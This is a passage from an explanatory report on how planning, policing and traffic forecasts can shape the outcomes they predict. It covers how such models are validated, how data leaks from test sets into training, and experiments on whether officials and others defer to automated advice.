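If the elasticity is at the low end, an ordinary traffic count would reveal the mistake, but at the high end, counts would match whatever forecast the government had built for. A single new road can also draw traffic from the roads around it, so its forecast may look right even where the elasticity for the whole network is low.

Extra traffic is not always a sign of waste. Garcia-López, Gómez-Hernández and Sanchis-Guarner (2024), in *Highway traffic in Britain*, used data from 2001 to 2020 and found that added capacity increased driving, with an elasticity different from 1. In their framework, the cost of driving does not rise above its original level, and travellers end up better off. Their measure covers benefits to travellers, but not carbon or noise.

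Appraisals may not count some of a road's largest effects as induced traffic. Officials often say that a road will "unlock" new housing, as the minister did when he approved the Oxfordshire scheme. Goodwin points out that appraisers may nevertheless attribute the traffic from those homes to the local plan, because the plan had already identified a need for them. He considers it inconsistent to credit the road with making the homes possible without also attributing their traffic to it. The case for a road can therefore also depend on a forecast of how many homes an area needs.

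### The households that never formed

English councils have long started their housing plans from projections of how many households will live in their area. Statisticians forecast the number of people in each age group, then multiply it by the share of that group who head a household. They estimate those shares from past years, when a shortage of homes may have kept people living with their parents or sharing with friends.

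Suppose a town has 10,000 people in their late twenties and early thirties. When homes were cheap, half of them headed a household. After years of housing shortage, only 40% do, so there are 4,000 households instead of 5,000. The age group is now expected to grow to 11,000. If 40% still head a household, there will be 4,400 households, and the town appears to need 400 more homes. If half did, as before the shortage, there would be 5,500 households, and the town would need 1,500 more homes.

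If the council plans for 400 homes and builders complete 400, about 400 households will form. The projection will look accurate because the other 1,100 households have nowhere to live and so do not appear in the data. The next projection starts from the same low share.

This became a practical problem in 2018, when the Office for National Statistics began basing its household projections on trends between the 2001 and 2011 censuses instead of trends since 1971. Projected growth in England fell from about 210,000 households a year to about 159,000. The lower share of young people forming households may partly reflect choice, such as staying in education for longer, so the new figure was not necessarily a bad forecast, but it was a much weaker measure of need. The government told councils to keep using the older projections.

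The government had also introduced a standard formula that year, which set targets above the projected figure where homes were expensive. For each point the ratio of house prices to earnings was above 4, the target rose by 6.25%, usually up to a cap of 40%. If prices in the invented town were eight times earnings, the formula would raise the figure from 400 homes to 500. The extra 100 would make up only a small part of the shortfall of 1,100.

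In August 2020 ministers proposed a replacement in *Changes to the current planning system*. Each council would start from its projected household growth or 0.5% of its existing housing stock, whichever was higher, so a low projection could no longer lower the starting point as far. The formula would then adjust more strongly for prices, with no cap, and the local figures would add up to 337,000 homes a year. Conservative MPs, including the former prime minister Theresa May, objected to large increases in rural and suburban areas, particularly in the south. In December the government gave way, keeping the 2018 formula with the old projections and adding 35% to the figures for the 20 largest cities and towns.

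The MPs did not need to understand household formation to challenge the formula, because they could see a number for each constituency and knew what their voters would think of it. They stopped the formula, but they objected mainly to where the homes would go. The retreat left both the old starting point and the problem of the missing households in place.

The government stopped using household projections in December 2024, when it adopted a formula that starts from 0.8% of the existing housing stock and adjusts strongly for prices. Past decisions still affect the result, because a town that blocked building for thirty years has fewer homes, and so a lower starting figure, than a similar town that allowed it. The price adjustment can offset this if the shortage has made homes expensive.

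### Patrols that find crime where they look

Forecasts of where crime will happen can reinforce themselves much faster than planning forecasts if they rely on crimes that the police discover themselves. A police force can send out patrols in the morning and add what they find to its records by night, while new planning data often take years to arrive.

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran an algorithm published by researchers at the company PredPol on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the algorithm would have sent police mainly to Black and low-income neighbourhoods, where they had recorded most drug crime before. When Lum and Isaac simulated 20% more recorded crime wherever the police were sent, the algorithm's crime predictions for those places kept rising.

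Danielle Ensign and colleagues explained the mechanism in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018) with a model of coloured balls in an urn. Each colour stands for a district. The police draw a ball, patrol that district and put the ball back, adding another of the same colour if they find a crime. Each crime they find makes them more likely to patrol the same district again, which gives them more chances to find crime there.

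Suppose patrols find crime on 60% of visits to one district and 50% of visits to another, and the urn starts with ten balls for each. If patrols were allocated in proportion to crime, the first district should get about 55% of them. But by the time the first district has 10,000 balls, the second typically has only about 3,200, so the first is getting 76% of the patrols. Its share keeps rising slowly towards 100%. Every crime in the records happened, but the error comes from counting finds without allowing for how often the police looked. Dividing finds by visits would recover the true 60% and 50%. Ensign and colleagues proposed a related correction, which discards more of the finds from the districts that police visit most.

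PredPol responded to the Oakland study by saying it did not forecast drug crime. Its forecasts relied on offences such as burglary, which victims usually report whether or not a patrol is nearby, so the feedback should be weaker. A randomised trial in Los Angeles, by researchers including two of PredPol's founders, found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between days when officers used the algorithm and days when they used analysts' maps. But the analysts' maps may have had the same bias, so the trial shows only that the algorithm did not noticeably add to it.

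Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing its budget, and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover forecasts about places. In August 2025, the British government announced plans for an AI crime map by 2030.

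### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A crime forecast can also prevent the crime it predicts. If police patrol a street because of a forecast and deter burglars there, the forecast will look wrong even if it was correct. The news site The Markup reported in 2023 that fewer than 0.5% of some 23,600 Geolitica predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, matched a crime later reported. Bad forecasting is a much better explanation for this result than deterrence, because a Plainfield police captain said the department had hardly used the predictions, if at all.

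Drivers produce the same effect when they follow a route forecast. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of an app that names the fastest road, which then fills with drivers following its advice. An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how retraining can fail to fix this. Suppose drivers avoid a bridge and leave it clear whenever the app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, but jam it whenever the app puts the chance lower. If the developer retrains the app each night on that day's traffic, it will alternate between predicting a certain jam and a clear road, and it will be wrong every day. The best available forecast is 50%, but the retrained app would never settle on it. The app would do more good by splitting drivers between routes than by trying to predict the jam.

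Many forecasts have much weaker effects. Perdomo and other researchers studied an early-warning system in Wisconsin schools and found that it was good at identifying pupils likely to drop out. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. An overseer could mostly trust the accuracy of such a forecast, but would still need to check whether anyone benefits from it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) suggests sorting models by how strongly they can change their surroundings and how serious the change would be. A small error in a forecast of library visits might then need little attention, while a patrol forecast would need much more, even if its effects were modest.

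Forecasts and targets are often meant to change what happens. A flood warning succeeds if people move their cars and the predicted damage does not occur, and a housing target is supposed to lead to housing. The 35% that ministers added to housing targets for the largest cities in 2020 was openly a policy choice, so nobody would count the resulting homes as proof of an accurate forecast. A council that sizes a road to a traffic forecast is also choosing how much traffic it wants, but it can easily call the number a prediction and later point to the full road as proof that it was right.

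## What would show that a planning model works?

Councils have to judge a planning model before they build anything, so they cannot wait to check its forecasts against a traffic count. Modellers can show them that the code runs correctly, that the model matches data its makers already had, or that it predicts data its makers never used. Only the last is much evidence of how well the model will predict the future.

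### Code, calibration and validation

Programmers check code by giving it problems whose answers they know. If 1,000 cars enter a test network with a single road and the program counts 900 leaving, it has a bug. Passing such a check shows that the program carries out the model correctly, but the model may still be wrong. Forrester's program could have had no bugs and still relied on his guesses about migration.

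The next step is calibration, and many planning models stop there, mostly for practical reasons. Full surveys of homes, jobs and travel are expensive, so a modeller may have only one good year of data and want to use all of it. When Metro (2017), the regional government for Portland, Oregon, tested its land-use model, 2010 was the only base year its staff could practically use. A real forecast also can't be checked until ten or twenty years later. Rodier (2005), in *Verifying the Accuracy of Land Use Models*, knew of only one earlier study that had validated a land-use model, although planners had been using such models since the 1960s.

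Even modellers who set data aside for testing tend to end up fitting the model to it. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes how this happens in hydrology. The modeller fits the model to half the data and tests it on the other half. The test usually goes badly, so the modeller adjusts the model to fit the second half too. An overseer who hears that a model passed its validation should therefore ask whether anyone changed the model after seeing the results.

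### Two rules that fit the same town

Suppose a very small town has 100 residents and 50 jobs, and a survey counts 50 car trips each morning. One modeller's rule is that trips equal half the number of residents. Another's is that they equal a quarter of the residents plus half of the jobs. Both rules fit the survey perfectly, but they disagree once the town grows:

| | Residents | Jobs | Half of residents | Quarter of residents plus half of jobs |
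|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base year | 100 | 50 | 50 trips | 50 trips |
| Later year | 120 | 100 | 60 trips | 80 trips |

The council cannot choose between the rules using the base-year data, and testing them on data kept aside may not help. If the modellers test both rules on a second town with 200 residents and 100 jobs, each predicts 100 trips. The rules agree wherever there is one job for every two residents, so testing them on more towns with that ratio would not help. Testing them on a business park with 20 residents and 200 jobs would show which rule is more accurate, because one predicts 10 trips there and the other 105.

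Real models have far more parameters than these rules, which leaves more ways to fit the same data. Their errors can also cancel out, as they did in Portland. Metro's model forecast that 74% of the region's new jobs would go inside the urban growth boundary, the line that limits where the region can spread. The actual share had been between 73% and 80% in recent periods, so the total looked fine. But the model put only 54% of new retail jobs inside the boundary, when the actual share had been 74% to 86%, and offset the shortfall with too many industrial, health, education and public-sector jobs. Staff suspected that part of the retail error came from leaving out Washington State's sales tax. Oregon has no sales tax, so a model that ignores Washington's would send too many shops across the river.

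### Can anyone prove a model right?

Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a model of an open system correct. A bus strike would jam the high street, but a jam doesn't show that the buses are on strike, since a water main may have burst. Similarly, a correct model would match the traffic count, but a match doesn't show that the model is correct. Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where nothing outside can interfere. A city is open to recessions, new employers and much else that the model leaves out. A model becomes more believable as its successes grow in number and variety, which Oreskes and colleagues call confirmation, but it never becomes certain. They cite a review of five hydrological studies that compared earlier predictions with what later happened. None of the five models had predicted accurately.

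Many modellers reply that a model doesn't have to be true, only good enough for a stated use. Rykiel (1996) found that some writers on ecological models called validation essential and others called it impossible. Oreskes and colleagues answer these modellers by asking who decides what is good enough. They quote a hydrologist who accepted that if the data cannot support the accuracy a project needs, someone may have to choose an easier standard. A modeller with that freedom could keep lowering the standard until the model passed.

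This is a strong reason not to let modellers set their own standard, but a council can still test whether a model is accurate enough for a particular decision. It can choose the standard before anyone sees the results. Suppose a road needs a second lane if traffic exceeds 1,500 vehicles an hour, and traffic on similar roads has stayed within 20% of the model's forecasts. A forecast of 1,000 is then good enough, because traffic should not exceed 1,200, but a forecast of 1,400 is not, because traffic could reach 1,680. Oreskes and colleagues have a stronger case against the word "validated". It suggests that a model either passes or fails, so a councillor who hears it has no reason to ask how large the errors were.

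### Forecasting a decade that has already happened

One of the best tests available before a decision is to start the model in a past year, run it forward and compare the result with what happened. UrbanSim, a company that sells urban simulations, describes such a test in *How well do urban models predict the future of cities?* Its model of Kansas City started from 2010 and simulated the housing market year by year to 2020. The company compared the predicted number of households in each census tract with the 2020 census. The correlation was 0.974, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

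That figure sounds better than it is, because most neighbourhoods change slowly. Take four invented tracts and a lazy forecaster who predicts that nothing will change:

| Tract | Households in 2010 | "No change" forecast | Households in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| B | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| C | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,200 |
| D | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,900 |

The lazy forecast has a correlation of 0.993 with the outcome but predicts none of the growth or decline. UrbanSim's developers recognised this problem, so they also compared the predicted change in each tract with the actual change. That correlation was 0.734, which means the predictions account for about 54% of the variation in change between tracts. This is a good result for a ten-year forecast at that scale. But a model that predicted twice the true change everywhere would have a correlation of 1, so an overseer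 should also ask how many households the forecasts were off by. The developers also plan to use the same test to judge new versions of the models. If they keep whichever version does best, they will gradually calibrate the models to the 2020 census.

UrbanSim warns buyers about geographic constants, which are fixed corrections for particular places. For example, if a model predicts 800 households in a tract that has 1,000, the modeller can add a constant of 200. The model then matches the base year exactly, but the modeller still does not know why it was wrong, and the constant adds the same 200 households to every future forecast. UrbanSim used no such constants in Kansas City.

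Metro's test in Portland went less well. The model forecast that 61% of new households would own their homes, but the observed figure was 27%. For job growth in 72 zones, the best-fitting line between forecast and outcome had an R² of about 0.30, meaning it accounted for about 30% of the variation. The forecasts covered 2010 to 2020, while the observed ownership data ended in 2017 and the job data ran from 2004 to 2014, so the different dates may explain some of the mismatch. Staff also had doubts about the ownership data.

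The error that mattered most for policy looks smaller. The model predicted that 61% of new households would be inside the growth boundary, but the observed share was 71%. Metro uses this figure to decide whether to expand the boundary. If the region gained 100,000 households, the forecast would put 10,000 of them on the wrong side. Staff pointed out that the share had swung between 60% and 70% with the business cycle, and said they did not expect the model to forecast recessions. That is reasonable, but a twenty-year plan will probably span a recession, so councillors need to know how wrong the model is when one happens.

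Rodier's own test, in Sacramento, shows how to use a model with known errors. The model ran from 1990 to 2000 and put public transport's share of morning travel at 6.1% instead of 4.4%. It underestimated vehicle trips by 11% but total vehicle mileage by only 3%. The test was not fully independent, because planners had calibrated the model to data from 2000, the year it was supposed to predict, and the "observed" travel figures came from the calibrated model because no traffic counts were available. The model was also given the region's actual growth in population and jobs, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

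Rodier then ran the model without the roads the region had built that decade. The new roads increased mileage by 4.4%, more than the model's 3% error for mileage, so she treated this as meaningful. Vehicle trips changed by about 0.1%, far too little to be meaningful given the model's 11% error for trips. She suggests using uncertain models to rank options instead of trusting a single number, as long as they are not biased towards one kind of scheme.

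Ranking works when an error affects every option equally, but the two invented rules show how it can fail. A housing scheme with 40 residents adds 20 trips under the first rule and 10 under the second. An office with 30 jobs adds none under the first rule and 15 under the second. A council that wanted less traffic would choose the office under the first rule and the housing under the second.

### Changing the inputs and waiting for the outcome

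In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller changes one input or assumption at a time and sees how much the result changes. If a bypass is worth building only when fuel prices stay below a certain level, councillors should know that before they vote. The analysis also shows where better data would help most. But it can only vary what is already in the model, so it would not have revealed Portland's missing sales tax. It also can't show which model is right. Adding ten jobs changes nothing under the first trip rule and adds five trips under the second, and only a traffic count can show which rule describes the town.

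One useful test of a complicated model is to compare it with a simple rule. A forecast of "no change" requires no modelling, so a model that cannot beat it adds nothing to the forecast. San Jose in California compared a model for choosing which apartment buildings to inspect with the city's existing system of tiers. According to *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021), on past data the model's precision, the share of its chosen buildings that had violations, was 30% better than that of the tiers. A four-month field trial in 2017 confirmed the model's accuracy. This kind of comparison can make a model look better than it is if the existing rule is poor. If inspectors find violations in 20% of the buildings that the old rule picks, a 30% improvement raises that only to 26%.

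The most direct test is to compare the forecast with the outcome, but the result comes too late to inform the decision. The comparison can also mislead if the forecast helped to produce the outcome. It is still worth saving the forecast, its inputs and the model version, so that a later auditor can tell whether an error came from the model or from an input, such as a wrong guess about fuel prices.

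### When the answers leak into the training data

Developers of machine-learning models usually divide their records at random, train the model on most of them and test it on the rest. This works if the records are unrelated. But houses on the same street sell for similar prices, so if number 12 is in the training data and number 14 is in the test, the model can nearly copy the answer. Developers call this leakage, because information about the test cases has reached the model during training.

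Ahmed and Hawkins (2026), in *Residential Price Modeling using Spatially Validated Machine Learning Methods*, measured how much difference this makes. They trained models to predict house prices from floor area and from distances to things such as city centres and stations. They tested the models first on randomly chosen houses, then on whole areas that they had kept out of the training data. The table shows the range of R² over five tests of each kind:

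| | Randomly chosen houses | Whole areas held out |
|---|---|---|
| Islamabad and Rawalpindi | 0.92–0.93 | 0.11–0.68 |
| Toronto | 0.93–0.94 | 0.67–0.76 |

The random tests gave nearly the same excellent result every time, which could reassure a buyer. A second type of model had an R² of −0.03 in the hardest Pakistani area, so predicting the average price for every house there would have been slightly more accurate.

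Leakage can also change which product looks best. *CITYREP* (2026) compared 11 models that turn satellite images, street photographs or map data into descriptions of places, and used those descriptions to predict eight things, including population and land use, in eight cities. The researchers divided each city into a ten-by-ten grid and kept whole blocks out of the training data. When they held out random places instead, most scores rose and the ranking of the models changed. Models that rely on map coordinates gained a lot on detailed targets such as population, because they could estimate a value from neighbouring places. A council that chose a supplier based on scores from the random tests might therefore buy the wrong model.

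Holding out whole areas can make a test too harsh, because the held-out area may be unlike anything in the training data. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) argues for matching the test to the places where people will use the model. A valuer filling gaps between recent sales across a city can learn something from a random test, but a planner predicting prices in a new town needs a test that holds out whole areas.

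Dates can also leak information about the test answers, as *RainCheck* (2026), a study of rainfall forecasting in Bangladesh, shows. With a random split, the training data included about 80% of the other weather stations' records for the day being forecast, so a model could learn that it had been a wet day across the country. A model given only the station and the date scored 0.889, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When the researchers tested on later years instead, no model scored above 0.879, even with the previous week's rainfall as input. A traffic model would have the same advantage if its training data included readings from most of a city's sensors on a snowy day and its test data included the rest.

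### Outcomes that nobody recorded

If a council refuses a housing scheme, nobody finds out whether it would have flooded or jammed a nearby junction. Developers can therefore train and test a model only on schemes that went ahead. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in lending, where testing a model on approved borrowers gives a misleading measure of its accuracy for all applicants.

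Suppose a council approves 600 of 1,000 applications, and a model correctly predicts the outcome for 540 of the approved sites. The supplier can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. The other 400 applications were refused, so nobody knows how the model would have done on them, and its accuracy across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. The refused sites were probably riskier, so it is unsafe to assume that the 90% applies to them. Missing outcomes can also make forecasts look less accurate than they are, as Eliasson and Fosgerau showed for transport schemes that governments choose because of their high forecasts.

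Washington, D.C., found a problem of this kind in a model that predicted where inspectors would find rat burrows. Casey, Wilson and Yokum (*A Cautionary Tail*, 2018) trained it on two years of inspections that followed residents' complaints. Because some residents complain more than others, they left complaint histories out and used inputs such as building age, restaurants and alley conditions. They also tested the model on later months instead of random records. On average, inspectors had found burrows at about 74% of the 100 sites that the model rated most likely each month, compared with 46% of inspections overall.

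The team then sent inspectors to 100 blocks that the model had picked, whether or not anyone had complained, and they found burrows at 48% of them. The rate was about the same where the model had estimated a 50% to 60% chance of burrows (48% of sites) as where it had estimated 80% to 90% (46%). The model did well on new complaints over the same six weeks, with burrows found at 56% and 74% of sites in the same two groups. Residents had complained in fewer than 30% of the city's blocks during the training period, and the patterns in those blocks evidently did not hold in the rest.

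Different staff carried out the special inspections, which may explain some of the gap. The two teams both visited 25 sites and disagreed about eight of them. That much disagreement would make a real pattern harder to see, but it is unlikely to have hidden one as strong as the model predicted. San Jose's model may have done better in the field because the city inspects apartment buildings routinely, so its records depend less on who complains.

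A modest number of independent inspections can help correct a model. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined 9.6 million complaints from New Yorkers with about a million city inspections that complaints had not prompted, including street, park and food business inspections and checks for rats. The correlation between predictions from the combined data and real inspection ratings was 5.3 times that of predictions from complaints alone. That is a large improvement, but a correlation that started at 0.05 would still be only 0.27. The researchers also found that richer neighbourhoods report more problems when conditions are the same, so a city that relied on complaints alone would send them too many repair crews.

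### Testing a system from outside

The inspectors in Washington could test the model without understanding it, as long as they had its predictions, a list of addresses and the authority to inspect them. An overseer can do the same with a system whose code is secret or whose behaviour nobody can explain, if someone records the predictions before the outcomes are known. Testing on new cases also avoids most leakage, because the answers did not exist when the developer trained the system.

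Casey and colleagues inspected only blocks where the model's predicted chance of burrows was 50% or more, to avoid wasting inspectors' time, so they could measure false alarms but not how many infestations the model had missed. Someone checking a tool that flags risky planning applications should also examine some that it did not flag.

An overseer who can run the system can also test it by changing one fact at a time. In the invented town, entering 60 jobs instead of 50 would show which trip rule the program uses, because the answer would either stay at 50 or rise to 55. For a planning tool, the overseer might submit the same house extension once inside a conservation area and once outside. If the assessment stays the same, the tool is probably leaving out something the law requires officers to consider. These tests show how the system behaves, but the overseer still needs evidence from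 the real town to know whether it should behave that way.

Outside tests don't reliably rule out rare failures. If a system gets 100 test cases right, its true error rate could still be about 3%, since a system that bad would pass all 100 about one time in twenty. Over 10,000 applications, that would mean about 300 mistakes. Testing every combination of facts is impractical, because twenty yes-or-no questions produce more than a million combinations. The results also apply only to the version the overseer tested, so a supplier's update can make them out of date.

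Without the supplier's help, an outsider usually cannot tell which records the developer trained on, how many versions failed before the published one passed, or whether constants are hiding errors. A published report like Metro's answers some of these questions, and anyone who read it could see that the model was far off on home ownership. Courts can push for such evidence without judging the mathematics. In a 1980s case cited by Oreskes and colleagues, a US federal appeals court ruled against the government for making no effort to find out whether its model for setting power-plant emission limits was reliable.

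Washington's field test took four inspectors about six weeks. An overseer can't test a forecast of traffic or housing twenty years ahead in the same way, and has to rely on testing the model against past decades. The overseer can run those tests independently only if the supplier provides a working copy of the model and the old data to start it from.

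## Do people follow a machine's advice when it is wrong?

A council that tests a tool on new cases may learn that the tool gets 5% of planning applications wrong. The council still doesn't know how many wrong decisions it will make, because an officer reads each recommendation first and may catch the mistake. Psychologists have been studying whether people catch such mistakes in experiments since the 1990s. People often follow a machine's wrong advice, but not always more often than they follow the same advice from a person. They can also make fewer mistakes overall with a flawed machine than with none.

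Researchers divide the errors of automation bias into commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses something the system failed to flag. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards because the record contains no bad advice to question.

### The flight simulator

Much of the later research builds on an experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). It compared people doing a simulated flying task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

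Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker on the map, they had to press the correct button. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it stayed silent on six events and gave wrong directions on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

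Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, and 23% followed all six, although the correct information was on the same screen. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the gap between the groups "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design.

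The abstract of the 1999 paper also reports that people without the aid did better. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the totals in Skitka's report point the other way:

| Correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events where it gave wrong directions | 2.1 | 6.0 |
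| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students gained about 11 correct responses and lost about six. The comparison probably overstates how well the unaided group did, because its perfect score in the third row comes from subtracting its other scores from the total, and these students received no wrong directions to follow. If the aided students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the losses would have cancelled out the gains once it failed on about 20 events in every 100, compared with 12 for the aid they used.

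These conditions are very different from those in a planning office. A gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds, while a planning officer usually has weeks to consider an application and can go back to the file. The students were also taking part for course credit, and the result didn't affect anyone's home.

### Why people might defer

People may follow a machine's wrong advice partly because doing so saves effort. In *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots who flew aircraft with electronic displays, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described the bias as using the machine's cue as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information.

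*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people accept more of an AI's mistakes when correcting them takes effort. It asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some participants had to supply a correction whenever they marked a figure as wrong, and they accepted more wrong figures than the others did. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. Checking a number against a table is quite close to some of an officer's routine work. If a planning tool lets her accept its draft with one click but makes her write her own report to disagree, she faces a stronger version of the same temptation to accept mistakes.

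The flight experiment gives less support to this explanation. Students with the aid reported trying just as hard as the others and finding the task just as difficult. They were also no better at following the moving target, so the aid had not noticeably freed their attention for it.

People may also believe the machine is more reliable than they are. Beck and colleagues found that participants who liked AI missed more of its errors, and that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors did. But people can defer to a machine without overrating it. The students in the simulator thought the aid's directions were right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, yet they followed most of the wrong ones.

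Divided attention is a third possible explanation, since the joystick needed constant attention. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased reliance on automated advice, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed.

The last explanation is that people feel less responsible when a machine shares the job. In the simulator, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility also followed more of its wrong directions, with a correlation of 0.66. But they answered this question after flying, so some may have been explaining away their mistakes. Skitka's group later ran a similar task with 144 students, some alone and some in pairs, and the pairs did no better. *Computer Says No* (2021), on responsibility in organisations that use such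 systems, reports that people examine a decision more thoroughly when they feel accountable for it.

### Is a machine's advice special?

Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The third experiment's participants were civil servants. In the first experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Those told that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it than those told it came from a human expert. The later experiments found no automation bias either.

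The Dutch results conflict with the flight experiment less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Skitka and colleagues compared people who had a machine's advice with people who had none, while the Dutch experiments compared a machine's advice with a person's. The Dutch researchers would have found no difference between the algorithm and the expert if participants had followed both equally blindly. A council deciding whether to buy a tool at all needs the first comparison, and one deciding whether to replace a consultant with software needs the second.

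In the second Dutch experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found a different problem, which they call selective adherence. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. This pattern appeared in only one of the three experiments, so it may not be common. A planning officer who expects a hostel to cause trouble might similarly accept a forecast of noise complaints that she would have questioned for a block of flats.

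*‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They too trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Favouring advice they agree with can be sensible, because advice is more likely to be right when an experienced officer agrees with it. But a fair system will then do little to correct an unfair officer, who will reject its advice in the cases where he needs it. And if the system and the officer make the same mistake, the officer is unlikely to catch it.

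These studies are closer to planning than the simulator was, because the participants included officials judging a case from written evidence. But the cases were invented, and no applicant was waiting for an answer and no manager was reading the result.

### Teachers and the harsh mark

Another experiment on professional judgment did find that an AI label mattered, though only for some mistakes. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of its five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, for which 5 was too harsh and 8 was fair, while others saw work with only one, for which 5 was too lenient and 2 was fair. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that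 the 5 had come from a colleague or from an AI system, and then asked what mark the work deserved.

When the suggested mark was too harsh (a 5), the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair one if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.59 points, or about 14% further, if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects, regions and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, with a margin of error from about 8% to 36%. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

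The AI label lowered the student's grade by about a third of a mark. When the teachers thought a colleague had suggested the 5, they were already off by 1.39 points, even with the right answers in front of them. No group marked the same work without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of that error the 5 caused. But the error is much larger than the extra effect of the AI label, and an office that worried only about deference to machines would miss it.

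In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributed the greater deference to a harsh AI than to a lenient one to perceived competence, saying, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because the teachers rated the grader only after giving their own mark, and even in the harsh case they thought the AI was less able than a human colleague.

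Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology deferred most clearly to the harsh AI. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about some of these comparisons because the estimates overlap. If the pattern holds, a council that gives a new tool to its keenest users may be choosing the people least likely to catch its mistakes.

Marking resembles planning work in that a professional applies criteria to someone else's submission and the result matters to that person. If planning officers behaved like these teachers, they would correct an AI's unjustified approvals but let more of its unjustified refusals stand. Nobody has shown that they do, and an officer might not see refusal as the strict or competent choice, particularly if her council is under pressure to build more homes.

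### Cadets, the public and good advice refused

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The public group were aged 25 or under and had been to university, to match the cadets. Everyone decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They answered within seconds, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

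In the easier rounds, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets in 3.9%. These percentages are out of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjusting for differences between the groups such as age and practice scores.

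The cadets' training may explain the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the groups differed in other ways. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77% right and the public 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for this difference in skill, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of it.

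Neither the cadets nor the public were significantly more likely to change an answer on the AI's advice than on the human analyst's, much as in the Dutch experiments. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. This information made little difference to the public.

Kahn and colleagues also tried to measure algorithm aversion, and report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure almost certainly exaggerates aversion. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine versions of the task, there should have been about 1,560 easy trials with AI advice, and the researchers count 1,592. So they seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with a person's correct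 first answer, where keeping that answer isn't a rejection of the advice. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

There is also evidence that people reject good advice. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans overall. *Computer Says No* adds that people often value a human's recommendation more than a system's. Rejecting good advice can have consequences as bad as those of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected what it showed.

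### Advice from language models

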